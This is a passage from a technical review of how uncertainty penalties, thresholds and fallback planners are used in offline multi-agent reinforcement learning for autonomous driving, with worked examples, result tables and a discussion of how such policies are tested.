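Here a′ₖ is the joint action with k replacements, the Qⱼ are an ensemble of ten critics, and uₖ is the standard deviation of their estimates. The uncertainty acts as a weight instead of being subtracted. If uₖ is too small by the same factor everywhere, the weights stay the same, so weighting depends less on calibration than subtracting does.

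Suppose there are three vehicles, and the disagreements for one, two and three replacements are 0.5, 1 and 2. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the corresponding lowest estimates are 8, 9 and 12, the target uses a value of about 8.9 for the next state, instead of the 12 it would use with a full replacement.

Jin and Montana prove that the shift away from the recorded data grows only linearly with the number of agents that deviate. For a set S of deviating agents,

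shift ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × Σ TV(πᵢ, μᵢ), summed over the agents in S

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far agent i's new policy πᵢ differs from its recorded behaviour μᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof requires that the agents acted independently while the data were collected. If they did not, the sum gains an extra term κ, the distance between their real joint behaviour and what independent agents with the same habits would have done. For the merging cars, κ is about 0.46.

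The bound holds even when all the agents deviate, so partial replacement reduces the number of terms in the sum but does not turn exponential growth into linear growth. The bound is also loose. With γ at 0.95, ten agents that each differ from the recordings by 0.01 give a bound of 1.9, although the shift is a total variation distance and cannot exceed 1.

Jin and Montana point out that strong coordination in the data can also make the method fail. At the merge, replacing one car's action with "go" produces the unrecorded collision in the 48 per cent of cases where the other car was also going, while replacing both actions produces it every time.

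The test results fit this pattern. SPaCQL had the best score on 10 of 16 datasets from simulated games and robots, including all eight with random or mixed early-training behaviour. On one task, it scored 94 with random data, compared with 68 for CFCQL. With expert data, it scored 112, compared with 120 for CFCQL and 135 for the best method. Jin and Montana did not test it on driving. Human drivers constantly adjust to each other, so recordings of them probably resemble the expert data more than the random data.

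### What stabilised offline training

Whether offline training with several agents works depends on more than the penalty. In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), Lee, Lee and Zhang found that the way the critic combines the agents' values can make training fail even on expert data. They compared a plain sum with a mixing network, which can also represent how one agent's contribution depends on another's. The values stayed stable with the sum but grew exponentially with the mixing network.

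The mixing network can amplify errors. If it multiplies an error in the agents' values by 1.2 and γ is 0.95, each Bellman update multiplies the error by 1.14. After 50 updates, the error is about 700 times as large. The policy's updates then depend on the magnitude of the values, which makes the growth worse.

Lee and colleagues fixed this by rescaling. For each batch of data, the program subtracts the mean value from both the critic's estimate and its target, and divides both by the average distance from that mean, σ. The loss becomes

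(Q − target)² / σ²

Training treats σ as a constant, so the best solution stays the same, but the updates no longer grow with the values. With this change, the mixing network ranked first or second among the ways of combining values in 17 of 24 configurations.

Across 16,384 training runs, the value decomposition and how the policy was derived from the critic mattered much more than the rule for learning the values. The more reliable policies imitated recorded actions, weighting each by exp(α × advantage) so that better-than-average actions counted for more. Policies that maximised the critic's value with a cloning term sometimes did well but often collapsed. This second approach can work better for a single agent, because actions slightly outside the data can improve results, but with several agents, a small unfamiliar action by one could ruin the coordination of all.

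Lee and colleagues left out explicit pessimism penalties because these do not carry over naturally to later online training. Their results therefore do not show whether an uncertainty penalty would have prevented the collapses, but they do suggest that comparing penalties could be misleading if the underlying critic is unstable.

### Seven dynamics models for a motorway on-ramp

The most direct use of an uncertainty penalty for several vehicles is in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, from August 2026. The task is to reduce congestion where an on-ramp joins a motorway. The researchers simulated a section of the Hujin expressway with 2,500 vehicles per hour on the main road and 1,800 on the ramp. Connected automated vehicles made up 15 per cent of the traffic, and simulated human drivers made up the rest. The policy controls only acceleration,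 between −3 and 3 metres per second squared. The training data are about a million transitions from 1,000 simulated runs.

All the connected vehicles share one reward:

r = w₁ Σ (density × average speed) − w₂ Σ (acceleration)²

The first sum runs over 300-metre stretches of road, called cells, and measures traffic flow. The second runs over the connected vehicles and discourages harsh driving. There is no term for collisions or short gaps.

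No vehicle can observe the whole road section, so the program rebuilds the section's state from the vehicles' combined observations. One network summarises each vehicle's last ten observations and actions. A second network gathers the relevant parts of these summaries for each of the 12 cells and estimates the cell's density and average speed. The rebuilt state consists of these estimates and the positions and speeds of the connected vehicles.

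Two training terms keep the estimates realistic. The program must recover each vehicle's observations from the rebuilt state, and the state must change roughly as traffic-flow equations predict. For example, if a cell holds 12 vehicles and 3 enter while 2 leave, it should then hold 13. Adding the equations cut the average error against the true simulated state from 0.412 to 0.095.

Seven dynamics models then learn to predict the next rebuilt state and the reward from the current state and the joint action. Each trains on its own random part of every batch, as in a bootstrap ensemble. With μₖ for model k's mean prediction and μ̄ for the average of the seven, the uncertainty and the penalised reward are

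χ = √[ (1/7) Σ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖² ]

r̃ = r̂ − 0.5 χ

Rollouts last at most five steps and end early if χ reaches the 95th percentile of its values on held-out data. If every step resembled that data and the steps were independent, about 77 per cent of rollouts would last all five steps. The program discards the step that reaches the threshold, so the penalty never exceeds half the threshold. This removes the most unfamiliar joint actions from the policy's training instead of penalising them.

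This penalty accounts for the joint action because the models receive all the vehicles' actions together. If two connected vehicles accelerate in a combination missing from the data, the models' predictions can disagree even though each action is common. However, χ is a single number for the whole group, so one vehicle's odd manoeuvre lowers the reward of all of them, and χ does not show which vehicle caused it. χ also sums disagreement over every value in the state, so the penalty grows as more connected vehicles join, even if the disagreement per value stays the same.

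The state is also coarse, because it describes human-driven cars only through the density and average speed of each cell. If a human driver leaves a gap of 5 metres instead of 30, those figures may hardly change, so χ is a poor guide to uncertainty about close encounters.

The results in the table are averages over five random seeds, in seconds per vehicle. The methods without a dynamics model use a different algorithm and learn directly from the recordings.

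| Method | Travel time | Waiting time | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 145.81 | 0.99 | 85.44 |
| Online training in the simulator | 107.93 | 0.14 | 47.51 |
| Full offline method | 116.96 | 0.38 | 54.60 |
| Without the traffic-flow equations | 122.92 | 0.32 | 65.43 |
| Without a dynamics model | 120.69 | 0.38 | 57.10 |
| Observations joined end to end, with a dynamics model | 132.14 | 0.34 | 76.32 |
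| Observations joined end to end, without a dynamics model | 135.90 | 0.49 | 81.21 |

The full method cut travel time by 28.85 seconds, about three quarters of the reduction that online training achieved. The researchers compared versions with different state representations and traffic-flow equations, and with and without a dynamics model. But they report no run without the uncertainty penalty, so their results don't show whether the penalty contributed to the gain.

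The closest comparison is between the full method and the version without a dynamics model, which also has no rollouts or penalty. Their travel times differ by 3.7 seconds, which reflects the combined effect of the models, the rollouts, the penalty, the early stopping and the change of algorithm. Replacing the rebuilt state with the vehicles' observations joined end to end added about 15 seconds, with or without a dynamics model. A good description of the traffic therefore mattered much more than the dynamics models and the changes that came with them.

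All three measures describe traffic flow. The results include no collision rate or count of dangerously short gaps, so they do not show that the policy is safe. The data are also more varied than ordinary traffic logs, because the researchers generated them with driving policies that explored to different degrees.

### Why the penalty gives no warning on the road

After training, each connected vehicle chooses its acceleration from its own recent observations. It cannot calculate χ because it has no access to the rebuilt state of the whole section or to the actions that all the other connected vehicles are about to take. So although the penalty can make the policy avoid certain situations, a vehicle cannot use χ to detect that it has entered one.

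MPUR's finished policy also drives without an uncertainty estimate, but its designer could in principle keep the dynamics model in the car, because the model needs only the car's own observations and action. A central penalty also needs inputs from the other vehicles, which a car driving alone does not have. The car could compare several copies of its own policy or value network, which might reveal an unfamiliar observation but not an unfamiliar joint action. At the merge, both cars observe an ordinary ramp and choose an ordinary action. To detect the conflict before it happens, they would have to exchange their intended actions by radio and check the combination in time.

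The policies' observations also differ between training and driving. During rollouts, a network reconstructs them from the predicted state. On the road, the policies receive real sensor readings, so errors in the reconstruction become another source of unfamiliar inputs. The on-ramp paper leaves tests with field recordings and with sensing and communication faults to future work.

### Training without a central critic

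Central training is not always possible. Jiang and Lu describe vehicles from different companies, each with recordings of its own actions but not the others', so nobody can assemble the joint actions needed to train a central critic.

Part of their remedy is optimism about the other agents. It gives more weight to recorded transitions that led to good states, on the assumption that the others will also have improved by the time they act. The weight of a next state s′ is

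1 + (V(s′) − average V) / |average V|

Suppose that after car A went, the next state was worth 10 half the time, because B made room, and 2 the other half, because B did not. Dividing each value by the average of 6 gives weights of 1.67 and 0.33, so A trains as if B made room 83 per cent of the time. This weighting can help cooperating agents discover a better joint action, but it is risky among cars from different companies, and it works in the opposite direction to an uncertainty penalty.

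Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, reject both central training and explicit uncertainty estimates. They argue that central training requires information about the whole system, scales badly and performs poorly when communication is limited. They consider uncertainty estimates from neural networks unreliable, and thresholds like those in MOReL or in truncated rollouts subjective. Singh's measurements on the walking robot support the claim that the estimates are unreliable, at least in their size.

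Their method, MA-PMBRL, trains each policy against the worst dynamics model that is still consistent with the data:

π̃ = arg max over π of [ min over T in M of V(T, π) ]

V(T, π) is the return of policy π in model T. The set M contains every model whose predictions stay close to those of the best-fitting model on the recorded states and actions. In practice, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions must be at most a constant ξ. If the true dynamics are in M, the worst-case return is never higher than the true return.

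This produces caution about unrecorded actions without an uncertainty figure, because the average covers only the recordings. Suppose the best-fitting model predicts the gap to the car ahead with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the other models have the same standard deviation, and ξ is 0.02. A model in M can differ from the best-fitting model by up to 0.2 metres in all its predictions. If it differs only for an action that makes up 1 per cent of the recordings, it can differ by up to 2 metres, and for an action that makes up 0.01 per cent, by up to 20 metres. For an action that never occurs in the recordings, such as accelerating hard towards a braking car, there is no limit, so the worst model can predict a crash.

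The program searches for the worst model by gradient descent. At each step it changes the model's weights to lower the critic's value, then moves them back to the nearest point in M. The limit ξ replaces the penalty weight λ, but the designer still has to choose it, so the method doesn't remove the subjective choice that Wen and colleagues object to.

They also prove a bound on how far the learned policies fall short of the best ones. The bound requires the data to cover only what the best policy does, not every possible policy. But one term in the bound doesn't shrink with more data, and at their discount factor of 0.98 that term alone is thousands of times the highest possible return.

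Wen and colleagues tested MA-PMBRL with eight connected vehicles and 4 to 12 simulated human drivers on a 480-metre figure-eight loop with no signals at the crossing. Each vehicle trains its own model and shares recent data with vehicles within communication range. With a range of 100 metres, the vehicles travelled further on average than with five other learning methods, and they improved faster over the 20 training episodes. They still did worse than a conventional car-following controller with built-in knowledge of traffic. Extending the range from 100 to 200 metres increased the communication load about fivefold, while performance gains levelled off.

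These results do little to settle the argument about uncertainty estimates. Wen and colleagues did not test MOPO or MOReL, the penalised methods they criticise. They scored the vehicles by distance travelled and reported no collision rate. MA-PMBRL also isn't strictly offline, because the vehicles start with random actions and collect new data with their current policies in every episode. Unlike a fixed set of recordings, the new data reflect how the other vehicles behave now, which reduces the mismatch that Jiang and Lu describe. Wen and colleagues list data outside the training distribution as a problem their study does not explicitly address.

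## What the penalty does in a situation missing from the data

A policy can steer the car into an unfamiliar situation, for example by leaving a shorter gap to the vehicle ahead than any in the recordings. An uncertainty penalty discourages this by making such actions less attractive during training. It cannot prevent unfamiliar situations that the policy doesn't cause, such as an overturned lorry or a flooded road. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to conservative training in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, because cars on the road "cannot control the encountered driving cases".

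An empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio met such a case on 20 April 2026, when it came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to the US road safety regulator's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). The car detected the water but drove on at reduced speed, and the flood washed it into a creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop", according to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

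This did not test an uncertainty penalty, and Waymo's data may well have included floods. But a policy trained to prefer familiar situations would have encountered the same floodwater. Detecting the hazard was also not enough, because the car responded to it wrongly.

### When every action is uncertain

Suppose a car comes round a bend at 25 metres per second and finds an overturned lorry across its lane. The recordings contain nothing similar. An ensemble of critics scores three actions. The numbers are invented, and the penalty weight λ is 1.

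| Action | True value | Critics' mean | Disagreement | Mean minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −20 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Brake gently | −15 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

The disagreement is high for every action because the lorry causes it in each case. The penalty subtracts nearly the same amount from each score and leaves their order unchanged, so the car keeps its speed. Hard braking would get the highest score only with λ above 15, but in the car-following example from the first section, any λ above about 2.33 already makes the policy ease off when it should brake.

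Even this calculation assumes that the car computes the penalty while driving, but most of the policies in the earlier sections do not. If neither the recordings nor the rollouts contained an overturned lorry, the penalty never influenced how the policy responds to one, and the policy network extrapolates.

When the disagreement does differ between actions, the penalty can favour the wrong one. Networks tend to agree most about the actions they have seen most often. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) shows that by far the most common action in the Waymo recordings is driving straight on with almost no acceleration. Suppose the critics correctly rated hard braking higher than keeping speed, with means of 5 and 4, but their disagreement was 6 for hard braking and 3 for keeping speed. With any λ above 0.33, the penalty would reverse the order and send the car into the lorry. Keeping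 speed looks cautious here only because drivers usually do it. The cautious version of UMBRELLA had a similar problem when it stayed in its lane and cars ran into it from behind.

### Braking when the critics disagree

The overall level of disagreement in the table shows that the situation is unfamiliar, although the disagreement cannot identify the best action. A car can use that level to decide whether to let the learned policy drive. This requires an onboard uncertainty estimate, a threshold, and a fallback for when the estimate exceeds it.

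Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, built an early system of this kind for a 16-metre lorry on a simulated one-way motorway. Ten critics with random prior functions score ten actions once a second. The uncertainty of an action is the coefficient of variation:

c = standard deviation of the ten values / their mean

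In ordinary traffic, c settled at about 0.01 for the chosen action, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. Their rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100. For an action with a mean value of 80, the threshold allows a standard deviation of 1.6. The program picks the action with the highest mean value among those with c below the threshold. If no action qualifies, the lorry stays in its lane and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

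In one test, a car had stopped 300 metres ahead of the lorry, and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The training traffic had never included a stationary car. The critics gave the highest value to keeping speed, which would have caused a crash. Once the stopped car came within the sensors' range of 200 metres, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold and the lorry braked hard enough to stop in time. Stopping from 25 metres per second takes about 78 metres with that braking, but would have taken about 312 with the only gentler braking action, 1 metre per second squared. A standard agent with a single critic braked too late and crashed.

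The uncertainty in this test was orders of magnitude higher for changing lanes than for staying in lane. Subtracting it from the values would therefore have ruled out the lane changes, which the traffic already blocked, but it would probably have done little to make the lorry brake.

In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, far faster than any car in the training data. The critics gave the highest values to changing lanes in front of it. Their uncertainty was above 0.025 for the lane change and about 0.015 for braking gently in lane. The lorry braked gently, waited for the car to pass and then changed lanes. The margin was small, and a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed a collision.

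These situations were staged, and the threshold was off during the ordinary test drives, so the results do not show how often it would make the lorry brake for no reason. Hard braking is a hazard on a busy motorway. Hoel and colleagues also trained the critics online in the simulator, and critics trained on a fixed set of recordings might give a less reliable warning.

### Handing over to a conventional planner

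Zhou and colleagues wanted a fallback that could complete a manoeuvre as well as stop. Their method, uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL), combines a learned policy with a conventional planner. The planner samples seven possible paths, makes a simple prediction of how other vehicles will move, and discards any path predicted to lead to a collision. It then chooses the best-scoring path that remains, or brakes if there are none.

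Ten critics, each trained on its own sample of the data, compare the planner's action with the learned one. The learned action replaces the planner's only if it meets three conditions:

- its mean value is at least as high as that of the planner's action
- the share of critics that prefer it exceeds a chosen threshold
- training has used both actions at least a minimum number of times in similar states

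The vote alone would miss some unfamiliar situations. Suppose three critics give the planner's action values of 2, 5 and 8, and the learned action values of 3, 6 and 9. The values vary widely between critics, but all three critics rate the learned action higher. The spread is the same for both actions, so it cancels out when they are compared, as it did for the overturned lorry. The count of similar training examples can still block the learned action.

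That count also separates the paper's examples more clearly than the critics' variance does. The variance was 0.005 for a situation that training had used 431 times, 0.013 for one used 38 times, and 0.017 for one never used. However, counting is practical only when a few numbers describe the state. The program divides each number into ten steps, so 20 numbers would give 10²⁰ combinations, and almost every moment on a real road would be a new combination.

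Zhou and colleagues tested UBRL on left turns at a simulated junction without traffic lights, where the other cars react to the one being tested. Each test had 1,000 attempts, and an attempt failed if the car collided or stood still for too long. As training progressed, UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 per cent. A learned policy without the fallback did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps.

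In one drive, the learned policy was crossing the junction when it selected an action that had no examples in the training data. The critics' variance had risen from 0.007 to 0.028 in a fifth of a second, and the planner took over and braked almost to a standstill. The learned action would have accelerated the car to more than 5 metres per second, possibly into another vehicle. Less than half a second later, the learned policy took control again and completed the turn.

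A high voting threshold made the system hand over to the planner more often, and at a threshold of 1 the learned policy never drove. The extra handovers lowered the success rate once the learned policy drove better than the planner.

Zhou and colleagues describe the planner's performance as a guaranteed minimum, but the guarantee depends on the critics' comparisons being right. The minimum is also low, since the initial 67.2 per cent presumably comes mostly from the planner, which would mean that the planner failed in about a third of attempts. The unfamiliar situations in this test were ordinary traffic that an unfinished policy had not yet learned to handle. On a flooded road, a planner that checks only for collisions with other objects might find the lane clear and drive on.

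### Choosing a plan in an unfamiliar scene

Disagreement can also help a car choose what to do in an unfamiliar scene, provided that some plans are less uncertain than others. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble on recorded drives by the autopilot of the CARLA simulator. Each network k estimates how likely the autopilot would be to drive a plan y in a scene x. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), chooses the plan with the best worst-case score:

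max over y of [ min over k of log qₖ(y | x) ]

Suppose three networks trained on data without roundabouts score two plans. Driving straight across the central island gets −1, −2 and −15, while following the kerb gets −5, −6 and −5. A planner that used only the first or only the second network would drive across the island. RIP compares each plan's lowest score, −15 and −6, and follows the kerb.

The networks learned from a single simulated town that had no roundabouts, hills or unusually angled turns. The table gives the percentage of successful drives in places with these features.

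| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| RIP, average score | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| RIP, worst score | 87 | 88 | 42 |

Over 50 roundabout drives per method, comparing plans under several networks raised the number of successes from 10 to 21, or from 20 to 42 per cent. Most drives still failed, and Filos and colleagues conclude that planning with uncertainty is not always enough to recover.

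AdaRIP, the extended version of the method, therefore adds a threshold for a plan's uncertainty, measured as the variance of its scores across the networks. When the variance exceeds the threshold, the car asks an expert to take over, then trains on what the expert did. Success rates rose with the number of these demonstrations. In 50 drives that ended in a crash, the variance four seconds beforehand was a useful warning, while the likelihood from a single network was not. The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which is always ready. A human passenger would have to understand the scene and take control within those four seconds, in which a car at motorway speed covers about 100 metres.

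### Newer thresholds and fallbacks

With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer hazards but has more false alarms. If the uncertainty exceeds the threshold in 1 per cent of ordinary moments, a car that makes ten decisions a second will trigger the fallback once every ten seconds on average. *GEMINUS* (2025) describes a driving system that chooses among networks specialised in particular kinds of scene and switches to a general network when the choice is too uncertain. Its driving score was highest with a threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell when the threshold was higher or lower.

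Requiring evidence from several moments reduces false alarms but delays the response. A detector in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds up evidence over time. It took 8.2 steps to detect a change whose statistical form was known in advance and 12.4 steps when the form was unknown. Novel events are closer to the unknown case. At ten steps per second, the delay in that case would be about 1.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second would travel 31 metres.

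Another way to limit unnecessary interventions is to ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect the drive. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), when the car has low confidence about an object, it checks whether identifying the object would improve its plan, and asks a remote computer for help only if it would. For example, the car would not stop for an unfamiliar sculpture beside the road.

Fallbacks have also become more varied. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews systems that calculate which states the vehicle could soon reach and switch to a safety controller if any are dangerous. Others use large pretrained models to devise a fallback for the situation. Such a fallback could suit a flooded road better than a fixed rule, but the model may itself misjudge a scene missing from its training data.

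Measured gains from these additions are mostly modest. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a simple rule based on uncertainty raised the driving score by 1.7 per cent in simulation. In *ExecDiffuser* (2026), an uncertainty-aware forecast detected 87.6 per cent of the events that required a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. It wrongly passed cases as valid at a rate of 2.7 per cent overall and 5.1 per cent at junctions with a blocked view.

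Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used uncertainty both in training and on the road. Their policy learns online to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. When its uncertainty exceeds a high percentile of recent values, a rule-based expert drives for five steps, then cannot take over again for the next five. In fairly dense traffic, this raised the success rate from 0.67 to 0.74. Advice lasting a single step brought no improvement, and allowing expert advice for up to 75 per cent of training lowered the rate to 0.64, probably because the policy came to depend on it.

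The researchers then added a guard to the finished policy that slows the car to a stop when uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of values from validation drives. The success rate rose to 0.76, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. When training used a different measure of uncertainty, the policy reached 0.71 with the guard, while one version without it had reached 0.73. The guard also measures aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of returns that the policy has learned to expect. This uncertainty can make the car wait at a junction with a blocked view, but it may stay low when the car meets something the policy has never seen.

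### Seeking out the hard cases

A policy can practise uncertain situations instead of avoiding them. Guillen-Perez did this with offline reinforcement learning on the Waymo recordings. In *Mining the Long Tail*, five simpler networks first learn to imitate the drivers, each from a different 80 per cent of the data. The more their predicted actions vary at a recorded moment, the more often training uses that moment. Suppose a kind of emergency makes up one in 10,000 moments and the variance there is 50 times the average. In a batch of 512 moments, it would appear about 2.5 times instead of 0.05.

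The disagreement depends only on the state, so the reweighting keeps each state's recorded outcomes in the same proportions. A driver who runs a red light in one case out of 50 still does so in one out of 50 afterward.

Guillen-Perez trained all the policies with Conservative Q-Learning, so a general penalty on unrecorded actions remained in place.

| How training chose recorded moments | Collisions (%) | Off-road (%) | Success (%) |
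|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 16.0 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| All equally often, with a cloning term | 14.0 | 24.0 | 64.5 |
| More often if hand-written rules flag danger | 8.0 | 20.5 | 74.5 |
| More often if the driver's action is rare | 6.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 |
| More often if the networks disagree | 5.5 | 15.0 | 81.0 |

The reweighted policies also used a cloning term, so they are more fairly compared with the 14.0 per cent in the second row. The improvement is still large, but weighting by disagreement is not clearly better than favouring rare actions. Guillen-Perez reports 1,000 test scenes, but every rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests there were only 200. If so, the two best methods had 11 and 13 collisions.

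Reweighting can prepare a policy for events outside the car's control that a few recorded drivers met, whereas a penalty might only teach the policy to avoid them. But reweighting cannot add events missing from the recordings, so it would not prepare the policy for a flooded road if no recorded driver had met one.

A simulator can produce new cases. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) let 32 simulated road users share one policy network. Half of them try to drive well. The other half also earn a reward equal to the average rise in their three nearest neighbours' uncertainty since the previous step. If the three uncertainties change from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the reward is 0.2. Rewarding the level instead of the rise would encourage agents to drive up to neighbours that were already uncertain. As the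 ordinary drivers learn to handle one awkward manoeuvre, it stops earning a reward, and the others have to find a new one.

The uncertainty, estimated from five dropout passes, predicted failure well. Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 test drives by it. In the most uncertain tenth, 14.96 per cent of agents collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 1.01 per cent in the least uncertain tenth. If the same signal triggered a fallback, it would often do so unnecessarily, since 85 per cent of agents in the most uncertain tenth had none of these failures. The test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so the result applies more to difficult traffic than to new kinds of event.

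The effect on driving is less clear. Compared with ordinary self-play, the success score rose from 99.29 to 99.41 per cent on Waymo scenes. On two datasets the policy had not trained on, it rose from 97.97 to 99.12 per cent and from 78.03 to 82.39 per cent. But the collision rate on Waymo scenes also rose, from 1.92 to 2.25 per cent. The paper defines the score as the share of agents that reach their goal without colliding, yet it reports a score of 99.12 per cent on a dataset where 9.53 per cent collided. The paper must count collisions differently in the two figures, so the higher score does not show that the policy is safer.

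Rewarding uncertainty works in self-play because crashes in the simulator correct the critic's errors. Offline training has no such correction, so the policy should avoid uncertain actions, even if the designer also uses uncertainty to decide which recordings it is trained on more often. Self-play is limited to situations the simulator can represent. Its agents can find many new ways to cut each other off, but they will never encounter a flooded road unless someone has added flooding to the simulator.

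## How these methods are tested

Nearly all the evidence about uncertainty penalties in driving comes from recordings and simulators. The tests range from comparing a policy's output with a driving log to having the policy drive a real truck, and a policy can pass one kind of test and fail another.

### Scoring a policy without letting it drive

The easiest test to run is an open-loop test, which measures the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. This shows whether the policy has learned roughly what drivers do, but it is a poor measure of danger. If the recorded driver stayed in the middle lane and two policies each move over by one lane, or 3.5 metres, their errors are equal, even if one moves into an empty left lane and the other into a right lane occupied by a lorry. The test also suits offline reinforcement learning badly, because it counts an action as an error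 even when the policy has correctly replaced the recorded action with a better one.

Aich and colleagues measured how well open-loop errors predict driving performance. They used 82 variants of one imitation network that differed in layers, inputs, training length and the share of units switched off during the test. Each variant drove 36 routes in CARLA that averaged 1.5 kilometres. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. The table shows how strongly each open-loop measure correlates with this score, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

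| Open-loop measure | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| How often the policy steers in the wrong class (left, straight or right) | 0.22 |
| How often the steering error exceeds 10% of the recorded angle | 0.56 |
| Best of the earlier measures | 0.61 |
| Errors weighted by dropout uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Errors weighted by ensemble uncertainty | 0.80 |

The steering measures in the first two rows looked better in an earlier study by other researchers, which used only CARLA's simplest towns. Even the correlation of 0.69 accounts for only about half the variation in driving scores.

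Suppose two policies are tested at two moments, one on an open road and one at a junction where the uncertainty is nine times as high. The first policy has a steering error of 0.2 both times. The second has an error of 0.3 on the open road and 0.1 at the junction. Both average 0.2, but their uncertainty-weighted sums are 0.2 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.0 and 0.3 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.2, so the measure favours the second policy, which steers better at the junction. An overconfident policy could in principle lower its weighted error by having low uncertainty everywhere. But when Aich and colleagues took all the weights from a single model, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on the model.

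These correlations may overstate how well the measure predicts driving scores. It combines several kinds of error using optimised weights, which would give it an advantage if the weights were optimised on the same 82 variants. Variants with up to 30 per cent of their units switched off are also easier to tell apart than two good policies. In another test, with a small remote-controlled car on a long outdoor route, the plain action error predicted the driving score better than the weighted one. All the networks were trained to imitate recorded drivers, so the study doesn't show how well the measure would rank policies that improve on those drivers.

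Off-policy evaluation estimates the return a policy would earn, using only recordings of other drivers. One method gives more weight to recorded drives that resemble what the new policy would do. For each step, it divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the recorded driver's probability of taking it, then multiplies these ratios to get the drive's weight. As a result, a few drives can determine almost the whole estimate. Over nine seconds at ten steps per second, a drive gets a weight of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, if every action is 10 per cent more likely under the new policy, and 0.9⁹⁰, or less than 0.0001, if every action is 10 per cent less likely.

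The designer could instead train a new critic for the finished policy, or run the policy in the dynamics model. But these networks can have the same errors that the policy learned to exploit. In the MPUR experiments, the policy that failed every drive had the lower predicted driving cost, so a designer who trusted the prediction would have chosen it. In *AD4RL*, a driving benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024) considered off-policy evaluation too unreliable and tested all their policies in a simulator.

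### Replayed traffic, reactive traffic and test tracks

In a closed-loop test with non-reactive traffic, the other cars follow the recorded paths of real cars and don't respond to the tested car. The test can therefore penalise a safe manoeuvre or fail to detect a dangerous one.

Suppose a recorded driver on a motorway came up behind a slow lorry and signalled to change lanes. A car 8 metres back in the next lane slowed by 3 metres per second to make room. Four seconds later, the gap had grown to 20 metres and the driver moved over. Another car, 30 metres behind in the original lane, continued at 20 metres per second.

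A cautious policy stays in its lane and slows to 14 metres per second behind the lorry. A real driver following it would have braked, but the replayed car keeps its speed, closes the gap at 6 metres per second and hits the policy's car after about five seconds. A reckless policy moves into the next lane after four seconds without signalling. The replayed car in that lane has slowed down anyway, so the policy has a 20-metre gap and passes the test. On a real road, the other driver would have had no reason to make room, and the gap would have been 8 metres, or 0.4 seconds at 20 metres per second.

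Scoring rules can correct part of this. The nuPlan benchmark measures collisions for which the tested car is at fault, as *MDG* (2025) describes, so the cautious policy should not be penalized for collisions it didn't cause. Rules about collisions can't penalize the reckless policy, because no collision happens.

Henaff and colleagues used replay because a fair test would need surrounding cars that react as humans do, which itself requires humanlike driving policies, and these were not available. Most reactive tests use a simple formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which keeps a car in the centre of its lane at a safe distance from the car ahead. An IDM driver would brake behind the cautious policy. But it does not respond to cars in neighbouring lanes, even where two lanes are about to merge, and it brakes as soon as a car enters its own lane. A policy can therefore learn that forcing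 its way in always works. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces these drivers with learned ones whose behaviour is more varied, which makes the test more realistic but adds another network that can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

A test track adds real sensors, brakes and road surfaces, which can expose faults that no simulator reproduces. Selim and colleagues ran truck trials of this kind on a snowy track. But track tests cannot provide enough drives to show that collisions are rare. After 20 drives without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 drives without a collision. Researchers also have to use dummies to stage the events that matter most, such as a child running into the road.

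### nuPlan and InterPlan

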